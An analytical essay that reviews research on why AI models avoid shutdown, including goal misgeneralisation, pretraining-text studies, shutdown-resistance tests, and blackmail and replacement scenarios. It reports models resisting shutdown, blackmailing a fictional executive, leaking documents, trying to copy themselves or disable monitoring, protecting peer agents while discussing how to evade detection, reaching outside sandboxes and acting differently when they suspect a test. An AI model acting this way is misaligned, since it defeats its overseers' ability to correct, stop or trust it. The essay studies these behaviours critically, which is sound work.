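An agent might avoid shutdown because rewards strengthened that behaviour, because it learned the behaviour from human text, or because it worked out during a task that shutdown would interfere with the task. A finished model's behaviour can fit all three explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes.

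### How collecting keys became a goal

An agent that was never trained on text can't have inherited a behaviour from human writing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of this kind on simple video games, with only the screen's pixels as input. They were looking for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

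In one game, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. It picks up any key it touches, and opening a chest uses up one key. Only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, for example, the agent can open at most five chests, and it needs every key to do so. An agent that pursued keys, and opened chests when it came across them, would score about as well as one that pursued chests, so the reward hardly distinguishes between the two.

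The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless. The trained agent still made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, which reduced its reward. With the discount rate of 0.999 used in training, a detour of 100 steps would reduce the value of the last chest by about 10 per cent. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the small pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

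Training had taught the agent to pursue keys as a goal, though they were only a means of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys more easily because it came across them more often than it earned reward. Reasoning on the spot does not explain the hoarding well, since a correct plan for opening chests would ignore the spare keys. The remaining explanation is selection by reward, together with whatever made keys easier to learn about than chests.

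Staying switched on could become a goal in itself in the same way. But the agent in the maze had to fetch its keys, whereas an agent that nobody tries to switch off stays on without doing anything. The comparison therefore works best for agents that faced the threat of being switched off in training and could avoid it.

In the experiment with keys, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in one way and tested it in two kinds of maze. A fuller experiment would also train an agent in mazes with spare keys and check that it does not hoard them. The researchers varied the training in another game, CoinRun, where the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run right and generally ignored the coin when the researchers put it elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training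 levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. A similar precaution against self-preservation would be to include some training runs in which the agent gains nothing by staying on.

The CoinRun results also make it harder to say what an agent's goal is. The training method uses an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. In levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The parts of an agent could also differ in how they treat staying switched on.

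Developers can also change which levels the training emphasises without changing the reward in any of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two approaches in simple grid worlds. Standard training maximises average reward. If every level offers the same reward and running right fails in only one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. The alternative focuses on regret, the difference between the reward the agent earned in a level and the most it could have earned. This gives the rare level much more weight, because the agent does so badly there. In the experiments, regret-based methods produced the wrong goal less often than standard training, although they didn't always find the best policy.

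Thorstad doubts that results like these apply to large language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be pointless because the game rewards opened chests. But GPT-4o had been given the rules, and a model can explain that a habit is pointless and still have it. Thorstad is still right that we can learn very little from agents trained on a single game about how often large models pick up goals in this way. The maze agent had no concept of being switched off and couldn't read an instruction. A language model has already learned what keys and off switches are for, which might help it learn the intended goal much sooner, but it also has habits from its training text that the small agents never had.

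### Selecting a language model's answers

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) came closer to a selection experiment on a language model. Developers often train such models using people's comparisons between two answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why, so the reward model may also learn to favour anything that tends to accompany good answers.

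Hahm and colleagues first trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer prompts containing the words "can you" in two ways, either helpfully with a particular bias or less well with no bias. They did this for nine biases, including trying to stay in existence and asking for more information or resources. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. They then had the biased model write up to 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

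All nine biases, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, became more common as the number of answers to choose from increased. The most detailed figures are for a harmless bias, the use of the word "AI". The word appeared in 20 per cent of answers when there was no choice and in 60 per cent when the reward model picked the best of 16. When the researchers instead used the preferences to update the model's parameters, the share rose to 100 per cent. Shown two answers that were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias stopped growing.

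Choosing the best of 16 answers leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the increase must come from the choice. The effect also disappeared when the experiment removed the link between the trait and success, which a selection-based explanation depends on. This is good evidence that human feedback can spread self-preservation even if nobody prefers it. But Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately. They did not show that a model's better answers are normally the more self-protective ones, and they measured what the model wrote, not whether it would resist an operator.

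### Changing what models read

Researchers can test whether models inherit their behaviour from text by pretraining copies of a network on different text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with networks of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one copy on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most of the text about AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other documents from the same collection. They trained two more copies on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

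The researchers then gave each network short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. One action was worse but would help with many goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the main set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for a second set, to see whether any effect would carry over.

| Text the network read | Worse action chosen, main questions | Worse action chosen, second set |
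|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The networks had the same design and differed mainly in their training text, so the text very probably caused these differences. The size of the original problem is less clear. Guessing would produce the worse answer half the time, so the 45 per cent for the network trained on ordinary text doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave. Even the network trained on extra stories of bad AI did no worse than chance. The network trained on little text about AI may also have misunderstood some scenarios and picked the answer that sounded nicer.

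The experiment tests only part of the inheritance hypothesis. The filter removed writing about AI but left the far larger body of writing about people and animals trying to stay alive. If models learn self-preservation from people's fear of death, this filter would not have removed the cause. The questions also covered deception, flattery and other topics, so the change in shutdown avoidance can't be determined from the combined score.

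Tice and colleagues then gave all the networks the same further training, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences between answers. The effect of the initial training lasted. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network initially trained on ordinary text chose the worse action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the network trained on extra stories of bad AI, which had started out worse than the one trained on ordinary text, now did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. This result counts against a simple version of the inheritance hypothesis, in which the networks that start with the most self-protective behaviour should also end with the most.

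Adding documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training had a similar effect to spreading them throughout. The final rate was 15.2 per cent when the researchers added them late and 13.2 per cent when they spread them out. Training each network took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained only one of each kind, and small differences like this one could be chance.

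### Comparing stages of training

An easier method is to compare finished models trained mostly by reinforcement learning with others trained mainly on human feedback. But finished models usually also differ in size, age and pretraining text, and any of these could explain a difference in how often they protect themselves. Following one model through its training, or leaving out a training stage, is more informative.

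Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini without reinforcement learning. They started with a model that had only been through pretraining and gave it supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Most of the safety-relevant properties they studied in Gemini seemed to come from these two stages, though they warn that this may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. In a follow-up from Google DeepMind, one of the traits that set the fine-tuned version apart from other models was blackmail in an artificial scenario. Blackmail of this kind therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't show whether it came from pretraining or from the example answers. Removing examples with undesirable properties often worked poorly, so the fine-tuning data could still be responsible even if it contains no obvious bad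 examples.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: the training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, other training had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had left a gap and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap was largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the blackmail scenario Claude used tools on its own.

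The most direct evidence against an effect of reward is that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even in a run without the new training data. If the rewards had favoured blackmail, it should have become more common. This applies only to the rewards in those runs, and a different reward, like the one in the gradient example, could make blackmail more common.

The evidence that models fall back on pretraining is more indirect. In a scenario about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour was tied to the character it had learned to play. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced misbehaviour in the test scenarios, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which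 included documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

These results show that text can change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour originally came from text. The scenarios are also an imprecise measure of self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that they made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal. A model might therefore choose blackmail as the solution to a puzzle rather than to preserve itself.

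Kutasov and colleagues taught a model the right action directly, training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. The average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas, worked just as well. If selection had acted only on a habit of refusing, the examples closest to the tests should have worked best, so the model seems to have learned something more general from the reasons.

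De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a similar effect when they trained a small model to protect itself. Every example answer recommended keeping the AI running. Some gave only practical reasons, such as unfinished work, and others also explained why the AI had a stake in continuing. The researchers then tested the model in 36 new conversations about shutdown or replacement. The most explicit first-person reasons had the strongest effect. As a university help-desk assistant, the model kept arguing that it should stay available during a change of accounts, although the user had asked only for a short note. Self-preservation can therefore spread from a few examples to new situations, but the result is poor evidence for convergence because the researchers taught the behaviour on purpose.

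They also tested whether training in the opposite direction lasts. They took two versions of a larger model that had learned to accept impermanence, one trained only on example answers and the other trained first on documents about it. They then trained both further on harmless, unrelated material and measured how often each chose murder or copied itself out in test scenarios. At its worst, the version trained only on answers had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, compared with 39 per cent for the version also trained on documents. If the original model had misbehaved half the time and the training had reduced this to zero, the rates would have climbed back to 44 and about 20 per cent. The experiment used a single run of each kind, but it fits the idea that models drift back towards earlier habits when later training doesn't maintain the new ones.

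### When a rise in resistance may not be self-preservation

Fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to shutdown even when the examples never mention survival. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that would change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Resisting shutdown was one of eight target behaviours, along with recommending drunk driving and writing as if it were the nineteenth century. Each set had about 150 examples, and the researchers tested it by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Of the 6,575 sets they kept, 72 per cent had the intended effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

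The researchers searched for sets that worked, so these numbers don't show how often ordinary training has such effects. They also selected a smaller sample of 64 sets, eight for each behaviour, and found that 67 per cent increased resistance to shutdown. This result is more informative because at least 35 of the sets that increased resistance must have come from searches for other behaviours.

Ye and colleagues explain this result without supposing that almost any training brings out a universal drive. Before fine-tuning, the model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. Afterwards it engaged with them more often, and some of its answers counted as resistance. On this account, the training made the model give real answers more often, but may not have changed what it would do about shutdown. An experimenter can check this by also measuring how often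 the model engages with unusual questions on other subjects. If resistance rises only as much as engagement does, there is no need to suppose that the model has become more protective of itself.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies both the text a language model is trained on and the reward for accepting shutdown while holding the rest of the training fixed. Such an experiment would start with two pretrained networks, one trained on far fewer stories about survival and rebellious AI. Copies of each would then learn the same tasks, some losing reward when a shutdown interrupted their work and others earning full reward for interrupted runs. That makes four kinds of agent, and the experimenter would need several of each to separate real effects from chance. Late changes to the text had nearly as much effect as early ones in Tice and colleagues' networks, so the experimenter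 may not need to pretrain each network from the beginning.

The experimenter should test the agents before reinforcement learning and at regular points during it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a record of an agent at work to see what the agent does next. The study tested finished models, but the same requests could be given to every version saved during training. Some tests should also make avoiding shutdown useless, for example by cancelling the task just before the shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) similarly compares useful and useless shortcuts, although it varies the situation and not the training.

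If one cause were responsible for most of the avoidance, the results should look roughly like this:

| Change | Learned from text | Strengthened by reward | Reasoned out during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer stories about survival and rebellious AI | Avoidance falls | Little change | Little change |
| Full reward for interrupted runs | Little change | Avoidance falls | Little change |
| Task cancelled before shutdown | Little change | Little change | Avoidance falls |

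A reward-seeker would complicate the interpretation of these experiments, because it reasons during the task but would stop avoiding shutdown once interrupted runs earned full reward. The causes may also interact. If text mainly affects which behaviours an agent is likely to try, removing the stories would delay shutdown avoidance where reward favours it but otherwise make little difference.

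## How finished models behave when facing shutdown

Tests of finished models can show whether their response to a shutdown depends on the task, the instructions or something else. A model that avoids shutdown to finish a task should stop avoiding it once the task is over. A model that can't tell which of two instructions takes priority should comply when the user makes this clear. A model with some other reason to stay on may resist in both situations, and may resist more when the shutdown is permanent.

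### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

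Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the user had asked the models to solve the problems and nothing suggested that a shutdown would do more than interrupt them. He pays more attention to the runs in which the user also told the model to comply with a shutdown. In those runs, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the user added that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the user said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

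A constant push towards survival can't explain such a large change. A defender could reply that the instruction counteracted the push. This reply is better than most appeals to Omohundro's proviso, because the experimenters added the counteracting cause themselves. But the same instruction would also stop resistance from a model whose only goal was to finish the maths, so the results are no evidence of a push towards survival.

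One of Palisade's findings does seem to favour a survival motive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them they would never run again. The maths problems were the same, but the warning had consequences for the task as well as the model, because a model that never runs again can't come back to finish the problems. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by promising the model that another model would complete the list.

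Thorstad cautions against inferring too much from the study. It covered a single task, in which the models couldn't do any serious harm, and he thinks the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen. This last point is fair if we count only resistance that continued after the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

Models from different companies also behaved very differently. In Palisade's first trials, in May 2025, o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one. Chin writes that Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied under the same conditions. All these models were advanced for their time, which counts against the claim that any sufficiently advanced AI will avoid shutdown. Chin plausibly attributes the differences to particular training choices, but the companies'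 models also differ in many other ways.

### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they describe a similar test, which they ran mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect a series of problems and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, it learned that its next request would shut it down before it could submit anything. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

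| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| User says shutdown comes before everything else, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original wording, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

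The 7 per cent is compatible with Chin's statement that Gemini nearly always complied, because the researchers used different measures. Palisade counted only successful resistance. In the DeepMind test, any action other than an immediate request for the next problem counted as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early or save them. Some apparent failures were attempts to obey, in which Gemini did nothing as a way of accepting the shutdown.

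The third version is harder to interpret because the new wording specified both which instruction had priority and how to comply. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The exact wording clearly matters, since Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the test.

In the last row of the table, Gemini had already submitted its answers, and it complied with shutdown in all 1,000 runs, even without the clarified instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs. By then, staying on no longer helped with the task. If o3 had a strong general motive to keep running, it should have resisted here too.

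A weak motive could have escaped notice. A model that resisted 0.3 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. A model might also prefer to keep running but care more about following instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results do not rule out a mild preference of this kind. An experimenter could look for it by letting the model choose between stopping and continuing when it has no task left and no instruction either way.

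Warning the model that it would be wiped was a less informative test than it appears, because the clarified wording had already brought compliance to 100 per cent. A small increase in the motive to resist might have had no visible effect. Adding the warning to the second version would have been a better test, because Gemini did not comply immediately in 16 per cent of those runs, so the rate could have risen or fallen.

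A critic who commented on the DeepMind post thought that "ambiguity" missed the point. The critic argued that the models had reasoned that a shutdown would interfere with their goal, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that they complied with the clearer instructions because following instructions took priority. The critic expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that anyone could write instructions against every harmful means to an end.

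One of the researchers replied by separating narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model infers that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. In the general kind, reinforcement learning has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought the narrow kind could explain everything the researchers had observed. The critic answered that there is no separate general kind, because a model only has to reason further to conclude that staying on would help with many more tasks.

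The critic is right that Bostrom's argument needs only the narrow kind. These models seem to have met the reason claim's condition while they still had answers to submit. But the prediction about longer tasks is a training claim, and the DeepMind experiment doesn't support it because it never varied the training. The result after submission also shows that a model can treat staying on as useful for one task and stop seeking it afterwards.

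Thorstad's example of his dog helps with the remaining disagreement. The dog picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when asked. We can say that the dog prefers to eat the thing when nobody objects, and to let go of it when Thorstad asks. A model could likewise prefer to finish its task until someone clearly tells it to stop. To find out whether this preference has a limit, an experimenter could keep the shutdown instruction perfectly clear and make the task more and more important, from maths homework to an urgent medical calculation. If the models had only been confused, they should keep complying. If they had been weighing the task against the instruction, some of them should begin to resist.

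### Threats of replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave sixteen models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat put the highest rate of blackmail at 96 per cent.

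The researchers then varied the reasons a model might have for doing harm. In one version, the company planned to replace the model with a newer one that had the same objectives, and some models still resorted to blackmail. A model acting only to achieve its objectives should not have resisted a better successor that would pursue them. These cases are therefore the strongest evidence in the tests that something other than the task can make a model resist.

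The blackmail doesn't show that the models wanted to survive. A model might have doubted that its successor would pursue the same objectives equally well. It might also have recognised a familiar plot, in which someone under threat discovers a powerful person's secret, and continued the story as human authors usually do. Lynch and colleagues had also deliberately removed less harmful options. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by threatening a different character with dismissal and giving the model the same secret. If the model were equally ready to blackmail the executive for that character's sake, the familiar plot would explain more of its behaviour than a desire to survive.

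Another version removed the threat of shutdown but kept a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new strategy. In a scenario about a military contractor, all sixteen models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. A threat of shutdown is therefore not necessary for this kind of misbehaviour. A model that harms its employer with or without that threat may be pursuing its assigned goal too single-mindedly, and self-preservation would then be one of several results of that pursuit.

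Chin reports that telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made them do so less often but didn't stop them. The clarified wording in the DeepMind test was more effective, perhaps because it specified what the model should do when its task conflicted with the shutdown. A ban on blackmail rules out only one response to a similar conflict and leaves the conflict unresolved.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also found that a model's behaviour depends on how strongly it is told to pursue its goal. Its researchers in effect told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs, and let it find messages about its coming replacement. By Chin's account, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs and to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong instruction, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1 per cent. Apollo's researchers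 regarded these as tests of what o1 could do, and didn't claim that it was inclined to act this way in ordinary use.

More recent Claude models have scored at or near zero on the original blackmail test. Chin warns that the same underlying motive, to defend a goal or overcome an obstacle, will appear in other ways. He supports this with four faults that Anthropic found in later tests: secretly tampering with code, helping a user commit fraud, misrepresenting transcripts to influence later decisions, and encouraging someone to share private information. But most of these faults would not obviously help keep a model running, and the claim that they share a cause with the blackmail needs independent evidence. Without it, one could attribute any new fault to the same motive and claim that a model with no faults was hiding it. This part of Chin's argument is close to an inner-force explanation,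 although he denies that the models have an inner will to go on existing.

In the replacement version of *Agentic Misalignment*, the model was the system that the company planned to replace. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that also puts the model in its successor's position. It defines self-preservation as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the assigned objective. The model sees test scores for a system in use and a possible replacement, which always scores better. The experimenter presents each scenario twice, once telling the model that it is the system in use and once that it is the possible replacement.

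Suppose the current system scores 76 and its proposed replacement scores 82. A model guided by the scores should give the same advice whether it plays the current system or the replacement. If it recommended the switch in 90 per cent of cases as the replacement and 60 per cent as the current system, the role would account for the difference of 30 percentage points. The model could be defending its position when it has one or promoting itself when it doesn't. Adding a third role, such as an outside adviser, would help to separate these explanations. If the model also recommended the switch 90 per cent of the time as the adviser, the bias would arise mostly when it plays the current system.

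### When another agent faces shutdown

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford had AI agents supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which draws on a report in the newspaper *Bild*. They did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. Some discussed how to avoid detection, and one said that shutting the other system down would be comparable to murder if it destroyed that system's memory or identity.

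The press has not described the result consistently. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), which introduces an interview with Hagendorff about his team's study, says that 38 per cent of agents sabotage their own shutdown. That is different from protecting a partner, which doesn't by itself make an agent more likely to keep running. By the definition used here, protecting a partner is self-preservation only if the agent expects the partner to protect it in return.

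Instrumental convergence could still explain such behaviour if the agent needed its partner to complete a task. However, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), in the German magazine ZUERST!, reports that the researchers gave the agents no task that the shutdown would have endangered. It also reports that explicitly banning interference reduced the attempts without ending them, and that describing shutdown as routine reduced them too. ZUERST! is partisan and its account is second-hand, so these details need confirmation from the study. If they are correct, the need to complete a task explains little of the behaviour, and the wording explains only part of it.

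Human writing is a more promising explanation. People object much more strongly to killing someone than to letting them sleep, and a model that has learned this pattern might object more strongly to a permanent shutdown than to a temporary one. It might also respond less to a shutdown that sounds like ordinary maintenance. AOinform reports that the researchers think the agents reproduced behaviour and arguments from their training data.

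A University of California team had already found models protecting one another, a behaviour it called peer preservation. Fortune (2026) reports that this happened more often when the models knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned from how readily people protect others, but also mentioned a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, a model with an aversion to harm should also hesitate to delete a person's only copy of a manuscript, whereas solidarity with other AI systems would give it no reason to hesitate.

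Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suggests that this apparent loyalty may be only statistical mimicry of human behaviour. It also quotes Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, who thought it safer to say that "models are just doing weird things" and to try to understand them better. His caution is reasonable, but mimicry can adequately explain the behaviour if it predicts which situations will produce it. Researchers could test this by describing the same shutdown in words used for death and in words used for repairs, then repeating the comparison with models whose training text contained less about either.

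Neither study gives a reliable estimate of how often models protect themselves. A better comparison would test the same model on its own shutdown and a partner's, described in identical words. If it resisted only its partner's, concern for others would explain the resistance better than self-preservation would. If it resisted both equally, it might be resisting shutdown in general.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

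If advanced AI had an inherent tendency to seize resources or escape control, we would expect newer and more capable models to do so more often. Anthropic has tested successive models for how often they use something outside their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did this in 39 per cent of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

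The test measures overreach, and a model can overstep its bounds to finish a job without any concern for its own survival. Still, the rate fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level in a newer model, which is hard to reconcile with a constant push towards greater overreach. Simpson made much the same argument from the horses that became smaller. As with the horses, a reversal is much weaker evidence against a bias than against a constant push, because training could have suppressed a behaviour that the model still learns very easily.

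Two versions from one company are also too few to show a trend. Someone could pick another pair of models and find an increase, and the three models that resisted most in Palisade's test were the most capable of the thirteen. To establish a direction, researchers would need to run the same test on a long series of models from several companies and have a record of how the models' training changed. Without that record, it is likely but not established that the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent happened because the developers trained the resistance out.

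### Suspicion of being tested

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better in the sandbox than it would elsewhere. Suppose that it never went out of bounds when it suspected a test, and otherwise did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, the same rate as Mythos 5. For suspicion to explain the whole improvement, to an overall rate of 3.1 per cent, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92 per cent of scenarios. That is high, but a model that regularly looks for signs of a test could reach it. If it suspected a test half the time, its overall rate would be 19.5 per cent, and suspicion would explain only about half of the improvement.

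Suspecting that a shutdown message is a trick can also make a model look worse. In the DeepMind test, Gemini's written reasoning often included the idea that the message might be a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite it. This idea appeared in 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at once, and in 89 per cent of such runs when the user had told it in advance to allow a shutdown.

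The increase doesn't mean that the instruction made Gemini more suspicious. Without the instruction, Gemini failed to comply at once in about 930 of the 1,000 runs and voiced the suspicion in 33 per cent of these, or about 300. With the instruction, it failed in about 160 runs and voiced the suspicion in 89 per cent of these, or about 140. Suspicious failures therefore became less common, but other failures fell more sharply. The instruction may have removed most of the ordinary failures and left those in which Gemini thought it was supposed to beat the puzzle. Checking this would also require knowing how often Gemini voiced the same suspicion in runs where it complied.

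Chin reports that in Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude was much more likely to blackmail the executive when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. If Claude behaved better because it suspected a test, the results underestimate how often it would resort to blackmail in a real situation. But the reasoning may not show what caused the behaviour, since a model already inclined to blackmail might be more likely to write that the situation is real. An experimenter could address this by making some scenarios more realistic while keeping the choice the same, instead of sorting the runs by what the model wrote.

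Thilo Hagendorff's University of Stuttgart page lists a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff titled "Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour". Even if models' suspicion that they are being tested has little effect on average, it might still have a large effect in shutdown tests, which often rely on an unlikely coincidence, such as the model discovering an affair hours before it is due to be shut down.

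### Incidents outside the tests

Cases from ordinary use avoid some of this artificiality. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes several cases of unusual behaviour by OpenAI's internally used models, which the company disclosed in the autumn of 2026. One model, working as a researcher's assistant, learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes and privately messaged the researcher about the coming interruption. It also asked for a missing access key, and once it had the key, it completed its move to the new environment by itself.

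The model treated the update as an interruption to its work and looked for ways to continue, which fits the kind of planning that training on long tasks would reward. Handover notes preserve the work whether or not the same instance resumes it, so a model acting only to keep itself running would have little reason to write them. But the move also made the model more likely to keep running, so it counts as self-preservation in the broad sense used here, even though the model had told the researcher about the interruption. A count of self-preserving acts could therefore include helpful behaviour that nobody would want to prevent, so researchers should record separately whether the operator knew and approved.

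Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, judged that the behaviour was not yet misalignment, meaning a departure from what people intend. He added that a model that thinks about shutdown and prepares for it could make other incidents more serious. That seems right, because the same foresight would help a model that had a reason to resist shutdown. In two other cases OpenAI disclosed, models gained access to a chip-design server and copied source code from a protected environment. Like the sandbox test, these cases show overreach, but neither involved a threat of shutdown.

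One well-documented case proves that a model can do something, but to work out how often models do it, we also need to know how many times they had the opportunity. If OpenAI's models had learned of a coming shutdown 50 times, one plan to restart would be a rate of 2 per cent. If they had learned of one 50,000 times, the rate would be 0.002 per cent. The number of reported incidents may also rise because companies use more agents or inspect their records more carefully, even if the models are no more likely to behave this way.

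The selection of cases matters too. There is little to report when a model reads about its shutdown and carries on working. Some striking cases also point the other way. The evaluation organisation METR documented agents that gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit their group, and i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) presents them as even sacrificing themselves. Anyone could collect such cases and conclude that AI agents are becoming selfless, or collect cases like OpenAI's and conclude that they are learning to survive.

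Incidents also go unrecorded when nobody is watching. Scientific American describes one in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running there from the start. To estimate how often incidents happen, a company would have to record every time an agent received information about its own shutdown, including the uneventful times. It would also have to record whether the agent still had work to do, what instructions it had, and whether it told its operator what it was doing. With those records, researchers could check whether agents in ordinary use behave like the models in the DeepMind test, which stopped avoiding shutdown once they had handed in their answers.
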